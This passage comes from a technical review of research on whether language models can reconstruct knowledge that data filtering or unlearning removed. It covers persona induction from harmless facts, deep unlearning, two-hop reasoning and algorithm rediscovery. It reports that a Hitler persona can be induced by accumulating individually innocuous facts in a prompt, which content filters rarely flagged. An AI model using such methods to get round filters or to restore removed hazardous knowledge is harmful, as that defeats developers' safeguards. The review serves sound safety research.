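These results address a related but different problem, because the training data explicitly stated the link between name and behaviour. They are relevant to filters that remove demonstrations of something but keep descriptions of it, since a model might then recognise an unlabelled example supplied by a user. The evidence that models do this reliably is thin, because the test succeeded for only one of three chatbots, and only with the larger model.

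### A persona that no document names

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and his taste in music, without naming him. The model began to answer as Hitler, including on subjects the facts didn't cover. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adapts the method to 44 historical and fictional figures and likewise attributes the effect to the pattern across many facts, since no single fact is harmful.

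Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on 90 short questions and answers, one of which gave the speaker's birthplace as "in Austria near the German border". They then asked for the speaker's name, town of birth, parents' names and year of birth. After two passes through the data, 71% of the answers matched Hitler, and after five passes 99% did.

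This is inductive out-of-context reasoning from 90 facts, whereas the cities experiment needed thousands of documents. The inference is also easier, because few people in history have been written about as much as Hitler, and a biography would list many of these facts together. The model had to identify a man its pretraining data already covered in detail, much as GPT-3.5 had to identify Paris.

Berczi and colleagues found that the same facts also induce the persona when they are given in a prompt. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler 50% of the time after about six of them. Prompting had failed in *Connecting the Dots*, and this result suggests that it failed because those tasks were hard or GPT-3.5 was weak, not because fine-tuning has a general advantage. Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned models on three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of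 birds, but these produced essentially no change of persona when given in a prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to fit a figure who is well represented in the pretraining data.

In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models passed the 50% mark within 3 to 10 facts in the prompt. The content filters they ran flagged 3% of the inputs that contained accumulated facts, compared with 24% to 33% of inputs that directly told the model to adopt the same persona. These filters screened prompts, not training data, but a training filter that judges each document separately faces the same difficulty, because no fact in the set is objectionable.

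A model that answers as Hitler may only be role-playing, without believing what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores whether a statement registers as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical personas. This raised the probe's score for false claims that the persona would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the researchers challenged those claims, the model stood by them only 14% of the time. These results matter less for withheld knowledge than for the worry that a persona changes a model's view of the world, because a model must work out who the facts describe before it can play him, and the documents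 left out his identity.

### Indirect evidence in ordinary text

All of these experiments start from a finished model and a small set of documents that researchers wrote for the experiment. Filtering happens before pretraining, on text that nobody designed to test inference. The closest evidence from pretraining concerns grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they checked whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect version. For example, a model that follows the rule should give "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence with "herself".

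For each rule, they used a filter to find the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction. Most of these filters came from earlier work by Patil and colleagues. The researchers then used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence were given more weight. They treated the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter did not pick out, about 2.5% of the text, as the indirect evidence. They deleted these sentences, trained a new model from scratch and compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

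Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more for every rule in all five models tested. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five rules had enough direct evidence to compare, and for those, deleting 60,000 indirect sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the construction.

The influential sentences were hard to find by their vocabulary. When Dai and colleagues instead deleted the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was closest to the test sentences, accuracy fell less than when they deleted the influential ones. The indirect evidence resembled the rule mostly in sentence structure, since it met some of the filter's structural conditions at about 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. But the evidence was fairly specific to each rule. Deleting the evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a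 median of 11.4 points, but on any other rule by only 0.3. If the indirect evidence for hazardous knowledge were equally specific, a developer could remove much of it with little effect on the rest of the model.

That is a big assumption, because a grammatical rule affects a great many sentences and a single fact does not. The models were also tiny, with about 67 million parameters. The researchers left the direct evidence in the data when they deleted the indirect evidence, so the experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to what a model learns from ordinary text, but not that it would be enough by itself. As evidence that it can be enough, Dai and colleagues cite Patil and colleagues, who in 2024 removed the direct evidence for these rules and found that models could still learn them, generally with only modest losses.

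### The distance from these tasks to a real filter

Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could infer unstated facts in cases that matter for safety, because those cases would require much more complex reasoning than their tasks did. Their data also made the inference easier than it would be after real filtering. Every document about cities gave evidence about one of the five hidden places and had a label identifying which one. In a filtered pretraining set, the evidence for a withheld fact would have no common label and would be scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents.

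They also suggest that pretraining might make the inference easier because its data is far more diverse than theirs. Their own results show how narrow training can cause problems. After training on thousands of parity questions whose answer was always 0 or 1, their models tended to answer other kinds of question with 0 or 1 as well. To test what the models had learned, the researchers had to include examples of the new kind of question, with different variables, in the prompt. The models that learned about cities predicted distances under 2,000 km badly, probably because they had rarely seen such short distances in training. A model that saw the same clues in varied text would be less likely to develop these problems. It might also see several kinds of clue, such as a city's climate and flight times as well as its distances.

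Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger for a hazardous fact. The doubt about 2024 models is less relevant now that much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 already needed only 90 facts to identify a person. Better models can make fuller use of weak evidence, but they can't settle a question when too little evidence remains, as with too few flips in the coin example.

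A less obvious difference is that in most of these experiments the model already had the answer as a concept. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of text about Paris before it was trained on documents about City 50337. Plausibly, each of those documents slightly strengthened the link between the label and the model's existing representation of Paris, until the model could use the label to recall the city's country and food as well as its name. The researchers had withheld only that link. A developer who filters out a whole subject also removes the descriptions that would have formed the concept, so the model would have to assemble it from other things it knows. The nearest case in these experiments is x + 883, where the model combined an operation it knew with a number that its earlier training had not made especially likely.

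## Deducing a deleted fact from the facts that remain

Two retained facts can be enough to recover a deleted one if a rule connects them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A developer deletes from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but the model keeps the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Anyone who extracts both facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

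The conclusion depends on the rule that the child of a woman's husband is also her child. The rule can fail in a real family, because Xavier may have had Wyatt with someone else. Wu and colleagues treat it as always true, which lets them work out exactly what a developer has to delete. Losing either of the two facts in the family example breaks the deduction, whereas losing a few coin flips hardly matters because the evidence from them adds up gradually.

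### Which facts have to go

Let K be all the facts a model has before unlearning, R a set of rules, and U the facts that the unlearning removes. The model is left with K \ U, and Ω(K \ U, R) is the deductive closure of those facts under the rules. Wu and colleagues say that a method achieves *deep unlearning* of a target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Unlearning is deep if nobody can derive the target fact from the facts that remain. If a method removes the target but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is called *superficial*. For example, deleting only the statement that Wyatt is Camila's child is superficial, because that fact still follows from Camila's marriage to Xavier and Xavier's being Wyatt's father. The unlearning becomes deep if the developer also deletes either of those two facts.

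Deleting all three facts would also work, but one of those deletions would be unnecessary. A deep unlearning set is *minimal* if the developer needs to delete every fact in it. The example has two minimal sets, one containing the target and the marriage and the other containing the target and the fatherhood.

The minimal sets grow when a model has the same relationships in several forms. Suppose it also has the facts that Xavier's wife is Camila, that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and suppose the rules let a reasoner reverse any of these relationships. The fact about Wyatt's mother directly implies the target, so the developer must always delete it. The developer must also delete either both statements of the marriage or both statements of Xavier's fatherhood. Deleting one of each fails because a reasoner can restore each deleted statement from its reverse. There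 are again two minimal sets, each now containing four facts.

Facts about brothers, sisters, aunts and uncles provide more ways to deduce a deleted fact. In the family that Wu and colleagues invented, a computer search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to delete for more than half of the facts, and deep unlearning of a single fact could require deleting more than ten. Finding the set that overlaps most with what a method has deleted is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large collection of facts. Their search instead builds sets at random. It deletes one fact from each combination that implies the target, does the same for each deleted fact, and then restores any fact it did not need to delete.

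The definition treats all minimal sets as equally good, but a developer may have reasons to prefer one. If other users need to know who Wyatt's father is, the marriage is the better fact to delete. Surnames also matter, because children in this invented family take their father's. Deleting the fact that Xavier is a father still leaves the model with two people called Ross. The rules don't use that clue, but a person trying to reconstruct the family would.

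### The cost of hiding one family relationship

The dataset covers 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules about families. At least one rule is doubtful as printed, because it makes a man the child of his wife's parents. A wrong rule like this could make some removal sets larger than necessary.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on these facts. They then tried to delete 55 family relationships, one at a time, with gradient ascent and three other methods. Negative preference optimization lowers the target's probability relative to the original model, but limits how far the two models may diverge. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. "Who's Harry Potter" also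 uses an overfitted copy, but it does not change the original's weights. Instead, it makes the words that the copy favours less likely when the model answers.

They measured recall and accuracy. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method deleted, for whichever minimal set it came closest to deleting completely. *Accuracy* is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still answers correctly. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it deletes, so they reported each measure at settings where the other was at least 80%. The table gives the results for the two larger models.

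| Method | Llama 2 7B: recall | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: recall | Llama 3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 75% | 77% | 73% | 72% |
| Negative preference optimization | 70% | 69% | 44% | 74% |
| Task vector | 58% | 64% | 48% | 63% |

No method reached 80% on both measures with any model. The fourth method did far worse, with 7% accuracy on Llama 2 and 19% on Llama 3. Even in the best result in the table, hiding one fact removed about 160 of roughly 700 others. Most of the damage was close to the target. With gradient ascent, both Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Gradient ascent could delete the target alone with little loss of other facts, so the heavy loss comes from deleting the supporting facts.

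The recall figures overstate how well the methods hid the targets, because a method with a recall of 80% can block fewer than 80% of deductions. In the example with four facts to delete, a method that deletes three has a recall of 75%, but the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts.

The three more effective methods worked better on the two Llama models than on the two smaller models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, so deleting one fact also weakens related facts. Four models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in age and training data.

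### Retained facts that suggest the target

Outside invented families, few facts follow from others with certainty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that a certain person runs a company, but may still retain the facts that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these proves the deleted fact, but together they make it likely.

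To measure this kind of support, Wei and colleagues took 200 facts about the real world that each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, already had. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence, following chains of up to three facts from the subject of the target to its object. They gave the collected facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and told it to use nothing else. It rated how firmly the target followed on a scale from 0 to 5. The effectiveness of the unlearning is the average of

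(rating before − rating after) / rating before

A score of 1 means the remaining facts no longer support the target at all, and 0 means unlearning changed nothing. The researchers also calculated the score using only the model's answer about the target, as in most earlier tests.

In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20%, and in more than half by over 30%. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the unlearning had barely worked. For example, one method's score on Llama fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

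The trade-off is clearer among the better combinations. The researchers checked 2,000 neighbouring facts that did not support the targets and recorded how often the model's answer stayed the same. Among the combinations that left at least 80% of those answers unchanged, the highest score was 0.585 on Llama and 0.534 on Qwen. Some combinations scored above 0.9, but the only one to do so on Llama left 17.5% of neighbouring answers unchanged. That model's result on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%, so a developer who checked only a general test would not notice that most answers about neighbouring facts had changed.

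One of their examples shows that the remaining facts may only weakly support the deleted one. After unlearning, a model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The evaluating model inferred the deleted fact from these two. This is a good guess rather than a deduction, because a company can own a building that another client's architect designed. If the deleted fact is private, though, a good guess may do as much harm as a proof.

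Wei and colleagues also compared o4-mini's ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The students tended to miss routes through collections of 50 to 100 facts, while o4-mini sometimes overlooked a step in a chain.

### Indirect questions to the unlearned model

An evaluator can also ask the unlearned model questions that it can answer only by using the deleted fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the deleted fact might be that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The indirect question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

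In the family example, a reasoner uses retained facts to deduce the deleted one. Here, the deleted fact is itself a step towards another conclusion. If the model answers correctly, unlearning may never have erased the fact, which would need separate tests to check. The model may also have guessed "Europe" from a French name.

Qian and colleagues built questions with six logical structures and tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They report *forget quality*, the relative drop in accuracy after unlearning. At 100% the model gets every question wrong, and a negative value means its accuracy rose. The table shows four of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The "chain" column covers questions like the one about Louis Joseph. In "elimination" questions the model rules out alternatives until one is left, and in "reasoning backwards" it rejects a premise because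 its consequence is false.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

Chain questions, the type that earlier benchmarks used, did not consistently reveal more than direct ones. In 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method, unlearning suppressed answers to chain questions more strongly than answers to direct ones. Elimination questions revealed much more when the developer had used gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or task vectors, and they were among the two hardest types to suppress for those methods on every model. This may be partly because a model needs little knowledge to answer a question that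 names the alternatives and rules out all but one.

Qian and colleagues also found that unlearning can weaken a model's reasoning. On a set of questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, the PALU method reached a forget quality of 93% with Llama but halved the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The RMU method kept 99% of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge. The team also applied techniques for recovering suppressed answers, and these often worked better on indirect questions than on direct ones.

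### Searching for the supporting facts and cutting them

If deleting only the target fact is too little and deleting everything around it is too much, a developer needs to find the few supporting facts from which the target can be deduced. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automates that search. In its example, the deleted fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model may still retain the facts that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both, which imply the deleted one.

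Their method prompts the model about Ron and collects the people and things it mentions, along with others that are missing from its answer but that a decoding tool can detect in its internal activity. It then prompts the model for how each one relates to Ron, repeats these steps for each one, and records every chain of relations that leads to Ginny. A second model discards chains that do not support the target fact.

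The last step is a *minimum cut*, a standard network problem. Each supporting fact is a link, weighted by the model's confidence in it. The method searches for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.90 that he is Ginny's father, 0.92 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.85 that she is Ginny's mother. One chain runs through Arthur and one through Molly, so the developer has to delete one fact from each. Deleting the two facts about Ginny's parents and keeping those about Ron's gives the lowest total, 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.75.

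Wang and colleagues tested this on two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. They deleted the target fact either alone, with all the supporting facts they had found, or with the facts in the minimum cut. "Support removed" measures how much weaker the supporting chains became. A chain's strength is the model's lowest confidence in any of its facts, and the chain counts as completely broken if the model gets any of them wrong. "NPO" is negative preference optimization, combined here with training on facts to keep. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 90.0% for Qwen3.5 and 81.4% for Gemma 4.

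| Model and method | Facts deleted | Support removed | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, NPO | Target only | 55.5% | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| | All support found | 94.7% | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, NPO | Target only | 38.7% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| | All support found | 99.9% | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 58.3% | 84.4% | 74.4% |
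| Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | Target only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | All support found | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Minimum cut | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut removed most of the support, and the share of neighbouring answers that changed was only about 6 percentage points higher than when the target alone was deleted. On Gemma, it left much of the support in place. In the row with 100% of the support removed, the model was ruined and got every reasoning task wrong. A measure that counts wrong answers as forgetting gives the same result for a ruined model as for one that has forgotten the facts, so the figures for support and damage only make sense together.

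The method can cut only the chains it finds. On Gemma, its search kept 1,376 chains, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels kept 2,794. The method also removed less of the support as the number of targets rose. On Qwen, averaged over five unlearning methods, it removed 99% with 50 targets and 73% with 200. Wang and colleagues think poorer coverage of the additional targets explains part of the decline.

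A graph of relationships also omits clues that nobody would record as relationships. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley's shared surname still suggests that they are related after the cut. The score measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting facts has fallen, not whether the model could deduce the target from those that remain.

### Whether a model makes the deduction itself

Wu and colleagues applied their rules outside the model, and Wei and colleagues used o4-mini to draw the inferences. Both methods fit the case of a determined user, who can ask the model for each retained fact and combine the answers, but they don't show that the model will produce the deleted fact when asked for it directly.

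To deduce a deleted fact from two others without writing anything down, a model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up the other before it produces the first word of its answer. Researchers call this *latent two-hop reasoning*, because each fact is one hop. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested it with invented facts, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

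They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs, with each fact worded 30 different ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought, to teach the models to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. The models could recall each fact in these held-out pairs, and they answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

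The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other answers. A model with a weak ability to combine the facts would have given the correct city at least a slightly higher probability.

#### Two attempts at a remedy

A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. If it stores the fact about Russ in a later layer than the fact about Hay, it retrieves the name of Russ's spouse after passing the layer where it could look up her birthplace. But if facts were scattered at random, the order would be right about half the time, so the ordering problem alone should still allow an accuracy of around 50%. Balesni and colleagues nevertheless trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into later ones, but this did not help. They also added a training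 signal that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person internally, which the model learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

They suspect that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. From "Russ is married to Hay" it learns to produce the name as an answer, and from "Hay was born in Showing" it learns to start from the name. Nothing in the training connects the two. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then use its own output as input. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, offers related evidence that models seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if they can use a chain of thought.

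#### When models do combine facts

Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions immediately when both facts had always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The same-document result may not involve any deduction, because the model can learn to associate "Russ" with "Showing" directly if they keep appearing together.

A further experiment rules out that explanation. The researchers taught Llama 3 only the first fact of each pair, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The second fact, such as who created Scala, was real, and the model had to know it from pretraining. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately, well above chance. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined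 the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues have no firm explanation for why one pretrained fact makes such a difference. If a model has to learn each fact both as an answer and as a starting point, a well-known entity such as Scala has an advantage, because pretraining data mentions it in many roles, while Hay appears in only two facts.

The difference between shared and separate documents is somewhat reassuring for developers who filter data. A filter is more likely to flag a page that puts two supporting facts side by side than two pages with one fact each, so it will tend to remove the pages that make an immediate deduction easiest. The Scala experiment is less reassuring because it suggests that fine-tuning a filtered model on one new fact may enable it to answer questions that also depend on what it learned in pretraining.

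### How often current models manage two hops

Facts left over after unlearning usually come from pretraining, so tests that combine two real facts resemble unlearning more closely. Their results are also easier to misread, because a model may have seen the combined answer in its training data and not need to deduce it. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) introduces SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to exclude such shortcuts. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

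The researchers tested 41 models. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, and 92.8% with a chain of thought. The results depended heavily on what linked the two facts. The best models exceeded 80% when the link was a country but reached only about 6% when it was a year, as in the Olympics question. The average over all questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can deduce a particular withheld fact. A model may deduce the answer immediately if a country links the supporting facts, but may fail if the link is a date or an obscure person.

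Newer models do considerably better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports results on a new set of questions about real facts. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so the scores do not measure progress exactly, but they do show that a model can now answer most two-hop questions, which earlier models usually failed.

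Deducing a deleted fact from others seems to require a large model. In one experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained on up to a trillion tokens had to give a person's year of birth by way of a second person. Nearly all answered the one-hop version perfectly, but most stayed close to random guessing on the two-hop version. Only the standard models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Several of the unlearning experiments used models of about this size, so even if those models failed to deduce a deleted fact, a larger one might still succeed.

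Chain of thought matters more than any of these differences. GPT-4o went from 7.6% without it to 92.8% with it on the same questions, with the same stored facts. A test that requires an immediate answer can therefore miss deductions that a model would make in ordinary use.

The family example shows that the form of a question can also matter. Suppose a model has lost the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt but still has the two original supporting facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. If a user asks for the name of Camila's child and wants an immediate answer, the model has to find Xavier and then Wyatt in a single pass, and a small model will probably fail. If it can reason in writing, it can first note that Camila's husband is Xavier. It may still fail to name Wyatt, because its other fact leads from Wyatt to Xavier and the reversal curse makes that fact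 hard to use in the opposite direction. But if the user asks whether Wyatt is Camila's child, the model can look up Camila's husband and Wyatt's father separately and find that they are the same man.

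## Working out a withheld idea by step-by-step reasoning

A model needs only a few written steps to combine a fact about a marriage with a fact about a father and reach a conclusion about a child. With many more steps, it might work out an idea that it never inferred during training and that no small group of retained facts plainly implies. It does this work after a user asks, and it can write out its reasoning, run code to check a result, and start again after a failure. A developer who examined the model beforehand might find no trace of the idea, because the model would not yet have derived it.

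Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed deleting a known result from a model and then asking the model to derive it again. Yang designed the test to find out whether models can make scientific discoveries, but it also shows whether they can recover deleted knowledge by reasoning. Researchers would delete the result together with its *forget-closure*, meaning its paraphrases, the smaller results that support it and the chains of facts that lead to it. They would leave the model some basic axioms and tools, and a program such as a proof checker would decide whether the new derivation is correct. The forget-closure cannot include everything that implies a theorem, because that would include the axioms. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on how much of this related material the researchers delete.

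### Making models forget twenty algorithms

Zhao and colleagues turned the proposal into an experiment with 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes and Strassen's for multiplying matrices. They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they made a separate copy of each model and had it unlearn that algorithm.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to refuse questions about the algorithm, because the original model almost never gave the readable but uninformative replies that earned a reward. The model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. An answer lost the reward if it explained the algorithm's central mechanism, even without naming it. The questions covered the concept but not the programming tasks used later, so that the model would not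 learn to refuse those tasks. After unlearning, the three models disclosed nothing about the target algorithm in 90% to 96% of their answers to test questions, on average.

The model then received a programming problem that called for the deleted algorithm. The prompt specified the program's task and required speed. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the program had to find the shortest routes from one point in a network of N points in roughly N² steps. The model could run Python code before submitting a solution, which had to pass a set of tests within a time limit based on the target algorithm's speed. If the solution failed, a second copy of the unlearned model diagnosed the error, and the first tried again. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of the three hint levels.

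The table gives the average share of successful trials across all 20 algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B write a long chain of thought before they answer, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct does not.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, high-level hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
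| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

With step-by-step hints, each unlearned model scored within about 11 percentage points of the original model given the same hints. The unlearned models could therefore still write the programs, and without hints they failed mostly because they lacked the idea.

### The nine algorithms that no model recovered

Success varied sharply by algorithm. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in more than 90% of trials on three algorithms and never succeeded on ten. All three models failed every trial without hints on nine of the 20 algorithms. For five of these nine, a high-level hint enabled at least one model to succeed, though often in only a few trials. Models recovered the other four, including Strassen's, only with the step-by-step explanation.

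The models were less likely to recover harder algorithms. Luogu, a Chinese programming site, rates standard problems by difficulty. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at levels 2 and 3 of its scale and none of the six at levels 4 to 7.

Moore's voting algorithm is the exception among the easier ones. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and replaces the candidate when the counter reaches zero. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never came up with this, even with the high-level hint, but it succeeded in every trial when given the steps. This suggests that an idea can be hard to think of even when it is short and easy to program.

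Some of the zeros are weak evidence about unlearning. Even before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had never solved the Strassen task without a step-by-step hint, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved it at all. Gemma is a fairer comparison because its score fell from 60.9% to zero.

Some of the successes are doubtful because Gemma probably still remembered much of Dijkstra's algorithm after unlearning. It disclosed something about the algorithm in about a quarter of its answers to test questions, and its success rate on the Dijkstra task was higher after unlearning (88.3%) than before (52.3%).

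Feedback helped the models succeed more often but did not increase the number of algorithms they could recover. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of trials with no diagnosis of its errors, 30.1% when it diagnosed them itself and 36.6% when a stronger model did. In all three cases it recovered half of the algorithms. Without feedback, its answers grew shorter each round, and it sometimes stopped attempting a solution or attributed its failures to the testing software. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends largely on the approach a model takes at the start of a trial, and that starting over is therefore more likely to produce a new algorithm than revising an earlier attempt.

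### Blocking only the name

In another intervention, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stopped the original models from producing the tokens that begin an algorithm's name. This took several rounds because Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra" once "Dijkstra" was blocked, and later "DJikstra". They eventually blocked 42 tokens for this algorithm, including those that begin the names of related algorithms.

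The experiment used four models that reason in writing, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Blocking the tokens lowered their average success rate by 23 percentage points. It also somewhat impaired ordinary reasoning, since scores on unrelated programming and mathematics tests fell by 3.7 and 6.0 points. But most of the 23-point drop seems to come from losing the names, which help a model recall the rest of an algorithm.

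The loss was greatest for some of the harder algorithms. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm splits a network in two by cutting the set of links with the lowest total weight. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved that task in 69.5% of trials with the name available and in none with it blocked. In one failed trial, it only compared the total weight of the links around each single point. The two larger models solved every task at least once with the names blocked, in only 32 trials each. These models still had all their knowledge of the algorithms, so this result does not show that they could reinvent them.

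The experiment makes the unlearning results harder to interpret. If a model can fail to produce an algorithm that is still in its weights, an unlearned model's failure does not prove that unlearning removed the algorithm.

### Why recovery is an approximate upper bound

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on how often the same model could have invented the algorithm if it had never seen it. Unlearning may leave behind some knowledge that should help, so a model trained without the algorithm should do no better. The nine failures are therefore more informative than the successes, which may be partly recall. A model that fails even with some leftover knowledge would probably fail without it.

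The bound is only approximate because unlearning can also damage abilities that a model would have if it had never seen the algorithm. Gemma's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0% after unlearning. It fell to 45.6% in the copy that unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method for restoring rearranged text and one of the nine algorithms that no model recovered. A Gemma model trained from scratch without that method would presumably have Gemma's usual mathematical ability and might have recovered the method.

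Failing all 128 trials also does not mean that a model can never succeed. If its chance of success in each trial is p and the trials are independent, its chance of at least one success in k trials is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model had a 1% chance of success on each trial, it would fail all 128 trials about 28% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. A user who can check answers automatically needs only one success. The bound applies only to the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, so the developer of a much stronger model cannot use it to estimate what that model could work out.

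### Models trained only on old text

Zhao and colleagues used unlearning because training a clean model without the algorithms would have cost too much. Training only on text from before a cutoff date produces another kind of clean model, because the cutoff removes all later discoveries at once. The developer only needs to know when each document was written, not what it is about. Instructing a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because the instruction does not reliably keep out later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

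In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters.

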